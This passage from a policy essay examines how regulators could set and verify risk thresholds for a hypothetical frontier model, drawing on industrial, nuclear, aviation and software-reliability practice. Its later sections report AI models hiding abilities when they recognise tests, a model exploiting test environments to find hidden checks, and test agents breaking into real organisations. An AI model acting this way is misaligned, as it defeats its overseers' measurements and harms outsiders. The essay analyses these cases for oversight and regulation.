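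The upper limits rarely decide a case, since even mining killed only about 1 in 14,600 of its workers in 1999–2000. Risks far below these limits can still lead to regulation. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, but HSE took action against landlords who skipped safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, even though such deaths were rare. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and an edition of the nuclear document hosted by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says other industries need not use precisely the same limits.

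American officials licensed reactors for years without directly addressing how safe was safe enough, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Until 1975 they had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee urged NRC to adopt numerical goals, and NRC adopted the final version in 1986. One goal was to keep the risk of dying in a reactor accident to no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in other accidents. Roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. Because the goals are relative, they become stricter whenever other accidents become rarer. The policy was not a regulation, but NRC credits it with influencing decisions such as whether to require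 changes at existing plants. In 1990 the commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998).

The aviation figure that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites from a 1988 document applies to each type of failure separately, which makes it sound far stricter than the others. Aviation regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so the regulators allowed new designs one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours. At the overall limit, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year has a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year from system failures. Engineers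 mostly calculate these rates from how parts fail, because no test programme could run long enough to measure them.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die together. If each of 50 million people has a 1 in a million risk of dying each year, about 50 die in an average year. They might die one at a time, or 1,000 might die together every 20 years. HSE addresses this difference with a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

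HSE based that limit on Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects a political decision about one existing site. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

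The simplest way to extend the limit to larger accidents is in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. If *N* is the number of people killed, the highest tolerable frequency per year is:

*f* = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)

Extending the limit to an accident that kills 1,000 people gives 1/5,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 100,000 a year. This assumes that one accident killing 1,000 people is exactly as bad as 20 accidents killing 50 each, and that a limit for chemical plants suits whatever caused the larger accident.

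Some regulators reject the first assumption and raise 50/*N* to a power greater than 1, which makes the tolerable frequency fall faster than the number of deaths rises. In 1980 the American advisory committee proposed a power of 1.2 for deaths soon after a nuclear accident, so that one accident killing 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 single deaths. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites has used a power of 2.

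| Power applied to 50/*N* | Highest tolerable frequency for 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1.2 | About 1 in 180,000 a year |
| 2 | 1 in 2 million a year |

The committee wanted to give the industry a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe. A large disaster can also overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, and a count of deaths leaves out these harms. The argument against a steeper curve is that each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. A regulator who spends money on preventing rare disasters may save fewer lives than one who spends the same amount on preventing common accidents.

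Larch's regulator could apply the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. The least worried expert puts the probability that Larch is dangerous at 0.5 percent. If a dangerous Larch would lead to an attack killing 1,000 people once a century on average, the risk is 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is five times the limit. If it would lead to such an attack only once in a thousand years, the risk is 1 in 200,000 a year and Larch passes, though it would fail under the steepest curve. Nobody has evidence for choosing between these two rates.

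The regulator would also have to decide what the limit covers. HSE applies its figure to a single site, pipeline or railway line. If 20 companies each released a model at the limit of 1 in 100,000, and the risks were independent, the public would face a total risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year.

### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

A company that stays below a risk limit may still have to reduce the risk further. British law requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of underground roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), an owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that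 preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable.

The court said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. So the owner has the burden of proof, and the comparison favours safety. HSE therefore expects a company to adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

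Suppose a better filter for Larch's biology answers costs £3 million and would prevent expected harm worth £2 million. The filter fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company must install it, because only a cost above £6 million would excuse the company from doing so. *Edwards* didn't specify a ratio, and HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what the duty requires. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and came before the 1974 act that now governs workplace safety. The case is therefore a rather weak basis for deciding how much a company must spend to avoid a criminal conviction.

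The American advisory committee was more specific in 1980, proposing that reactor operators pay for further improvements costing up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted. For economic damage, it proposed spending up to twice the expected loss prevented.

A reduction duty is useful when nobody can estimate a risk well, because HSE expects companies to start with recognised good practice whatever the estimate. A factory must put a guard on a dangerous machine even if it uses it for only a few minutes. But HSE acknowledges that new hazards may have no established good practice. A regulator could look at what other AI developers do, but if they all do too little, copying them won't make Larch safe.

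The cost of a precaution also depends on its timing. HSE generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant where the risk of death is above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little compared with making existing ones safer. Likewise, Larch's developer can remove the biology answers more cheaply before customers have built products that depend on them. That supports stricter rules before release than after, though refusing to allow the whole model's release could still be costly.

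Some hazards are too difficult to control to an acceptable level. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, in 1967 because nobody could find controls that reliably protected workers. A model whose safeguards users can easily remove would raise the same problem if its abilities were dangerous enough.

### Comparing with what exists, or with the benefits

Regulators can avoid estimating an absolute risk by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. In European transport regulation, this principle is known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues compare it to AI developers' use of marginal risk, but find that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Larch could add little risk compared with a rival's model but a lot compared with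 having neither model. Like the 510(k) route for medical devices, the method also accepts the existing level of risk. This is more reassuring for railways, which have long accident records, than for AI models that have been on sale for six months.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets no numerical limit, so each manufacturer defines the risks it will accept. The manufacturer identifies hazards and reduces the risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and finally by giving safety information. If a remaining risk still exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the medical benefits outweigh it. For example, an implanted defibrillator sometimes gives a patient a painful, unnecessary shock, but a patient likely to suffer a cardiac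 arrest is still better off with one. The manufacturer must also judge the remaining risks taken together and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

A patient offered a defibrillator would get both the benefit and the risk, and can refuse the device. Larch would help hospital patients and software firms, while the victims of an engineered virus might never have used it or agreed to its release. Benefits are a weaker reason for imposing a risk when the risk falls on a different group, so a benefit test for Larch would also need an upper limit on risk. The test would also be hard to carry out, because a defibrillator has one intended use and a general-purpose model has thousands.

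### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability of a given harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI consider risk thresholds better in principle because they are directly about what people care about. A company that sets one in advance also finds it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A risk threshold leaves room for new safeguards because it does not prescribe how the developer must reduce the risk.

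Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that a strict limit on risk would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Setting a limit also requires deciding how to weigh benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty in all these figures. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying on capability thresholds to make decisions and using risk thresholds mainly to help set them. A risk estimate can inform a release decision but should not settle it.

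To set a capability threshold this way, Larch's developer would start with an acceptable risk, such as 1 in 100,000 a year for an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then build a risk model of the steps from the AI model's abilities to the harm. If ten amateurs a year try to make a weapon for such an attack, Larch can raise each one's chance of success by at most one in a million without exceeding the acceptable risk. A trial with a few hundred beginners could not detect so small an increase. The developer would have to measure something else, such as whether beginners complete one difficult laboratory step more often with Larch's help, and use expert judgement to connect that result to the final risk.

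Since 2024, researchers have improved the risk models more than companies have changed their decisions. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that divides an attack into steps, estimates how likely each step is to succeed without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much AI changes those probabilities. The method then combines the probabilities statistically into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Others have adapted techniques from nuclear and aerospace safety.

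In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that leading developers still mostly used capability thresholds to judge whether a risk was acceptable. These thresholds can miss changes in the outside world. If the number of people trying to make a biological weapon doubles, Larch's test scores stay the same while the risk rises. Risk estimates have weaknesses too, because historical data on rare catastrophes are sparse or absent, and an exact-looking figure can hide how much of it is guesswork. The advice from 2024 therefore still holds, although a risk estimate for cyberattacks now deserves more weight than it did then.

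### Intolerable risks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on setting them.

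The thresholds cover eight categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; deception by models; persuasion and manipulation; toxic content; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. The first draft, from November 2024, defined only capability-based categories of malicious use. The drafters widened the scope after feedback and recent policy work convinced them that the most likely harms would build up gradually as AI spread through important services.

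For each danger, they recommend comparing the model with an appropriate base case and deciding whether the increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial". They also recommend a safety margin, because testers may underestimate what a model can do. For example, if the intolerable outcome is a model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, the developer might have to act when the model can help with half the steps. Thresholds should be "good, not perfect", and developers should err on the side of safety where data are limited.

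The comparison is easier than estimating an absolute probability, but "substantial" still needs a definition. Raman and colleagues do not draw explicit red lines, and they concede that risk estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may give a broad range instead of a clear threshold. Their definition of intolerable risk also includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". People disagree about which changes are unwelcome, so a regulator could hardly refuse a release on that basis without first settling a political argument. The wider scope is still useful as a list of harms to look for, but less useful as a list of reasons to stop a release, since discrimination by a hiring tool and help with a biological weapon call for different remedies.

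### Adding up risks and choosing who sets the limit

A model can pass the threshold for each risk and still be too dangerous overall. If Larch posed five independent risks of a deadly attack, each at 1 in 100,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 20,000. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among the possible failures. Their method works because every failure on the list results in the loss of an aircraft, and because they had a plausible guess at the number of possible failures, which was a hundred.

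Neither condition holds for Larch. Its possible harms include deaths, stolen money and discrimination, and nobody has agreed how much of one equals a given amount of another. HSE knows of no generally agreed way to weigh even the death of a child against that of an elderly person. The risks may also depend on each other. Someone could use Larch's hacking ability to steal a laboratory's unpublished methods, then use Larch's knowledge of biology to apply them, so testing the two abilities separately would underestimate the danger.

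Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge one risk at a time under their safety policies, which include little or no guidance on combining risks. They describe two existing methods of combining them. An assessor can add the risks together with weights, or can accept an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much. The second method could let a company offset a greater danger of biological attack by pointing to lives saved in hospitals. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An unacceptable mass-casualty risk probably should, because otherwise a developer could offset almost any danger by making a sufficiently useful product. A regulator could then limit the total mass-casualty risk and judge other harms under existing law.

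Companies currently set most of the limits for frontier models, whereas in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. A developer gains from a release while other people bear much of the danger, so it has a reason to choose a lenient limit. Limits also differ between companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what passing a threshold means. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI, and Raman and colleagues want deliberation among many affected groups.

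Estimating a risk is a different task from deciding how much risk the public should run. Developers know their models better than officials do, which is the best reason to let them set the limit, but that knowledge helps with the estimate rather than the decision. At Canvey Island, assessors estimated the danger, and ministers answerable to Parliament decided whether to tolerate it. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, as long as somebody independent checked the company's estimates.

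### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical level of acceptable risk for what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps run an electricity grid. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Once this duty applies, the company providing the system will have to make that judgement first, and the authorities may challenge it. Larch would come under Article 9 only if somebody used it in a high-risk system, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

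Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), interprets "acceptable" risk as risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and must reduce the risks until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. What is reasonable depends on the state of the art, so the acceptable residual risk should shrink as safeguards improve. A provider would probably fail the test if it ignored a solution that operators of similar systems had found to a problem that could black out an electricity grid. If no solution is known, the provider might argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for now.

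This interpretation gives providers and courts a workable method, but it has two weaknesses. First, Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which sounds closer to "physically possible" than to the "reasonably practicable" of *Edwards*, so a court could require more than Teichmann suggests. Second, the state of the art is only what people can currently do, and even the best available safeguard may leave a system far too dangerous. Teichmann accepts that a provider should not deploy such a system, but the Act sets no numerical limit, so it is hard to know when a system is too dangerous to deploy.

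A more basic objection is that Article 9 covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. An accident rate is an average over many people, and a regulator can reasonably accept a very low one in return for benefits that most of them share. But a right belongs to each person, so if a company's hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because they are disabled, the company can't justify this by showing that it hires everybody else faster, or that it rejects only one disabled applicant in a thousand for that reason. Ziosi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung on how hard it is to translate such harms into the terms of risk management.

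Teichmann partly accepts the objection. He expects residual bias that produces systematic discrimination to be unacceptable, however small, because it conflicts with the law. But he also suggests that some bias may be tolerable if the provider has done everything technically feasible. The two statements are compatible only if the tolerated bias stays within what discrimination law allows.

European law permits limits on many rights, including privacy, so these rights can sometimes be weighed against other interests. But a limit on a right needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and courts can review whether it is proportionate. A provider's calculation that a fairer system would cost too much meets none of these requirements. The principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) can guide how hard a provider must work to prevent violations of rights, but the law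 on each right determines which violations remain unacceptable.

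## What testing can and cannot prove about an AI model

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can check whether a model stays below it. Testing is the obvious way to check. It works well for frequent failures, but even a perfect test record proves much less about rare ones than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers ask a model *n* questions and every answer is harmless. Assume that each answer has the same probability *p* of being dangerous, and that the answers are independent of one another. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the testers can exclude any *p* so large that a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is where

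(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3 percent. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in their trials had.

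If Larch gives 10,000 harmless answers in testing, the rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that would be 30,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be zero, but the test results are consistent with both.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, which came from British rules for industrial sites, is far harder to test. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/100,000 shows that the test would require 300,000 years without a failure. The maker of a machine can shorten the wait by running many copies at once, but Larch's limit concerns attacks anywhere in the world, which can't be copied. Ten years without an attack after the release would exclude only rates above 0.3 a year.

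### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a computer would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

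Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to project how many faults engineers would have to remove to reach the aircraft standard. For one program they projected 23 faults, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a simple formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

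*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without one and about a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million. An observer who tests it for only 1,000 hours can be confident that it will run for a million only if they were nearly that confident before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so engineers must run the program for a long time again before they can trust it. Larch's developer made a similar change after the network tests, when it gave the model web access and more training.

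Testing driverless cars presents the same problem, with miles driven as the evidence. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

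Strigini defended RAND's conclusion in an online discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but said it assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that the driving record is the only evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until very many of these cars are on the road. Other road users would then be taking part in the test.

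Some software is easier to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could in theory be shown to meet the aircraft standard in about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Testers can likewise ask a language model thousands of questions in an afternoon, but someone also has to judge the answers, and a virologist may need an hour to judge one.

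### What a clean benchmark is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates how far a test that finds no harmful answers should change a regulator's mind. It compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that the rate is half as high. The table shows the effect of 520 harmless answers, the number of questions in AdvBench, a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of test questions).

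| Rate of harmful answers under the worse hypothesis | Effect of a clean result on the odds of that hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Divides them by about 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Divides them by about 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Divides them by about 1.003 |

A benchmark of this size can therefore provide good evidence about a common fault, such as insulting users, but almost none about a rare one. Even with 100,000 questions, a clean result halves the odds only if the rate in question is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that regulators demand other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

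These figures depend partly on the choice of hypotheses. A regulator learns somewhat more from the same test when comparing a dangerous model with one that never gives a harmful answer. But 520 clean answers still divide the odds that the model is dangerous by only about 1.005 if a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times.

### Why AI tests fall short of the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes independent trials that resemble real use, and tests of AI models often meet neither condition. Suppose Larch's 10,000 clean trials consist of 100 questions, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If the wording never affects the result, the testers have effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent.

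Test questions also have to match what users will ask. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. Larch's customers will run copies of it for weeks, but no test covered such long use. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but cautions that many cover only very specific problems. Many also contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms, and expert adversaries may find ways around them.

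Unlike the hazards a car meets on the road, those adversaries deliberately search for weaknesses, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to a model's safety. If only one wording in a billion gets past Larch's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds it once can post it online, and it may then work every time for anyone who wants to misuse the model.

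Testers may also fail to draw out an ability the model has, which researchers call under-elicitation. A model that fails a task when someone asks plainly may succeed with better instructions, suitable tools, more attempts or a little extra training. Kaur points out that a harm rate always depends on how testers ask and how they score the answers, as well as on the model. Medicine has the same difficulty. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

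Finally, some AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, a problem Butler and Finelli had no reason to consider because flight computers can't do this. If a model hides an ability whenever it recognises a test, the tests it recognises can all miss that ability, and repeating them doesn't help.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

One success can show that a model has an ability. If Larch guides a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure and the testers can repeat the result, Larch has that ability. A rule-out judgement, which is a finding that the evidence excludes a dangerous ability, is much harder to support. The testers must show that nobody, even someone with more time and skill than the testers, could realistically get such help from the model.

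In Kaur's framework, if a test wrongly reports an ability 5 percent of the time when the model lacks it, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 20. A benchmark that finds no sign of the ability barely changes those odds if the ability rarely appears in response to ordinary questions.

Good testers can still build up evidence that an ability is absent. Suppose an expert team would find a dangerous ability 90 percent of the time if Larch had it, and would wrongly report one 10 percent of the time if it didn't. Kaur uses these rates as an illustration, and they are not measurements of any real team. The regulator starts from a 30 percent probability that Larch is dangerous. If the team finds nothing, that probability falls to

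(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

If a second, independent team also finds nothing, the risk falls to about 0.5 percent, below the regulator's 1 percent threshold for withholding the model. By Kaur's calculation, one result from such a team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark questions about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

The usefulness of a team's results depends on how often it reports a dangerous ability in harmless models as well as in dangerous ones. If it did so in 90 percent of both, its reports would provide no information. The two teams must also be independent, because the second result adds little if both use the same methods and have the same blind spot.

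A model's ability to recognise tests can put a floor under the probability of danger. Suppose that 5 percent of dangerous models would hide the ability from every test and so pass as often as harmless models do. However many tests Larch passed, the probability that it was dangerous could not fall below

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2.1%

The regulator could never get below the 1 percent threshold by repeating these tests. It would need evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested, such as a study of its internal workings.

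The beginners' trial can miss rare successes. If 300 people tried to complete the whole laboratory procedure with Larch's help and all of them failed, up to 1 percent of beginners might still succeed. Excluding a success rate above one in a million would take 3 million beginners. Test results are more convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the model is far from having it. If beginners with Larch's help can't complete even the easiest step, and skilled testers can't improve on that, the regulator doesn't need to estimate how often someone would complete the whole procedure. This is also the reason for requiring a safety margin.

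### One model with three scores

In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published its test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

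METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about the hidden checks or the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
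| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly. A regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has a reason to be less strict, because a criminal won't mind if a model breaks the rules. But a model that finds the answer to a test hasn't shown that it can do the work, and a real target may have no answer to find. The highest figure could therefore overstate the model's abilities as much as the lowest understates them.

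METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but this is a weak way to rule out such capabilities. A trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, which is when a regulator most needs the test to work.

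METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also detect more serious tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release can't show whether such a model is safer or just better at hiding its misbehavior, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

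OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When a test reaches the public

A test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

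METR investigated the incident separately and reported in August that isolation between the agents had failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI later paused some of its latest models' training for two weeks.

Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had set up some evaluations incorrectly, and that its models had broken into three real organisations in tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The company also paused external cyber evaluations,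 so the incidents reduced the supply of new evidence as well as harming outsiders.

These breaches are strong evidence of ability, since the models got into organisations that had not agreed to be targets. They are also a reason to regulate testing as well as release, because a regulator whose powers began at release could not have prevented them.

Cohen and his co-authors described a choice between realistic and safe testing for agents capable of escaping human control. The same choice arises with models that developers can still stop. A sealed simulation protects outsiders, but it may leave out important features of real networks. If the test has access to the internet, one configuration mistake can turn it into an attack. Drug law offers a partial answer. An American company generally needs clearance from the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, and the participants must consent.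 A similar rule for AI could require an independent check of the containment before dangerous tests, and live monitoring while they run.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single test can show that Larch is safe enough, so the company has to combine several kinds of evidence. It can present them in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a checklist of required practices, a safety case has to support a claim about the system itself. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that such a claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "Larch is safe" is therefore too vague, but the company might claim that a public release on the company's own servers, with a biology filter, keeps the risk of a biological attack below a given limit.

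| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch gives beginners little help in the laboratory | Expert testing and the beginners' trial | Under-elicitation, or a model that recognises tests |
| The filter blocks most of the help that remains | Attempts by hired experts to get past it | A new way around it that spreads online |
| The company would notice misuse and stop it | Drills in which staff imitate dangerous users | Users who look innocent, or who already have the advice |
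| The evidence still applies to the current model | Version records and repeated tests | New tools or further training |

The layers can compensate for one another's weaknesses, but developers can easily overestimate how much. Suppose the model's refusals, the filter and the monitoring each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, only 1 in a million gets past all three. But a request that seems harmless enough to get past one layer may get past the others for the same reason. If a request that gets past the first layer has a 50 percent chance of getting past each of the next two, 1 in 400 gets past all three.

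Software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. Littlewood and Strigini report that this did improve reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates, because that would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

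A developer might also cite its record of safe releases. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company with five safe releases would therefore have a 6 in 7 chance of a safe sixth, and about a 14 percent chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

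Monitoring after release adds evidence from real use, including uses that the testers didn't anticipate. It is most useful for harms that begin with small, visible incidents. The company can't wait for biological attacks to happen before it responds, so it has to look for earlier signs, such as users who repeatedly try to get around the filter. It also needs the power to act on what it finds. A company that has published its model's weights can't monitor the copies that other people run.

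### How much confidence a safety case deserves

A safety case can itself be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study an expert who makes a claim about a system's probability of failure but has some doubt about the claim. Let *y* be the highest probability of failure if the claim is true, and *x* the probability that it is false. In the worst case, a false claim means that the system is certain to fail, so the overall probability of failure is at most

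*x* + (1 − *x*) × *y*

Suppose the regulator is 99 percent sure that Larch's safety case is right and that the risk of an attack is below 1 in 100,000 a year. The remaining 1 in 100 chance that the safety case is wrong is a thousand times the claimed risk, so it could account for nearly all of the total risk. A flawed safety case would not make an attack certain, but if it meant one attack a century on average, the doubt alone would contribute 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit of 1 in 100,000. The regulator would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of the safety case before the total could meet the limit.

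A clean test proves so little that it is hard to see how anyone could be very sure a frontier model is safe at present. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, and found it difficult to put a number on their confidence in it. The attempt still showed how to improve the safety case. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which possible flaws in the argument to investigate first.

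Larch's regulator could use a safety case in the same way. The weakest claim is probably that Larch gives beginners little help, because it rests on four days of testing. The beginners' trial might strengthen that claim, but more network tests would not. The company could also make a more modest claim that its evidence can support. For example, to release Larch with the biology answers switched off, it would mainly have to show that users can't switch them back on or get the same help another way.

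## Experts, their discretion and the procedures that bind it

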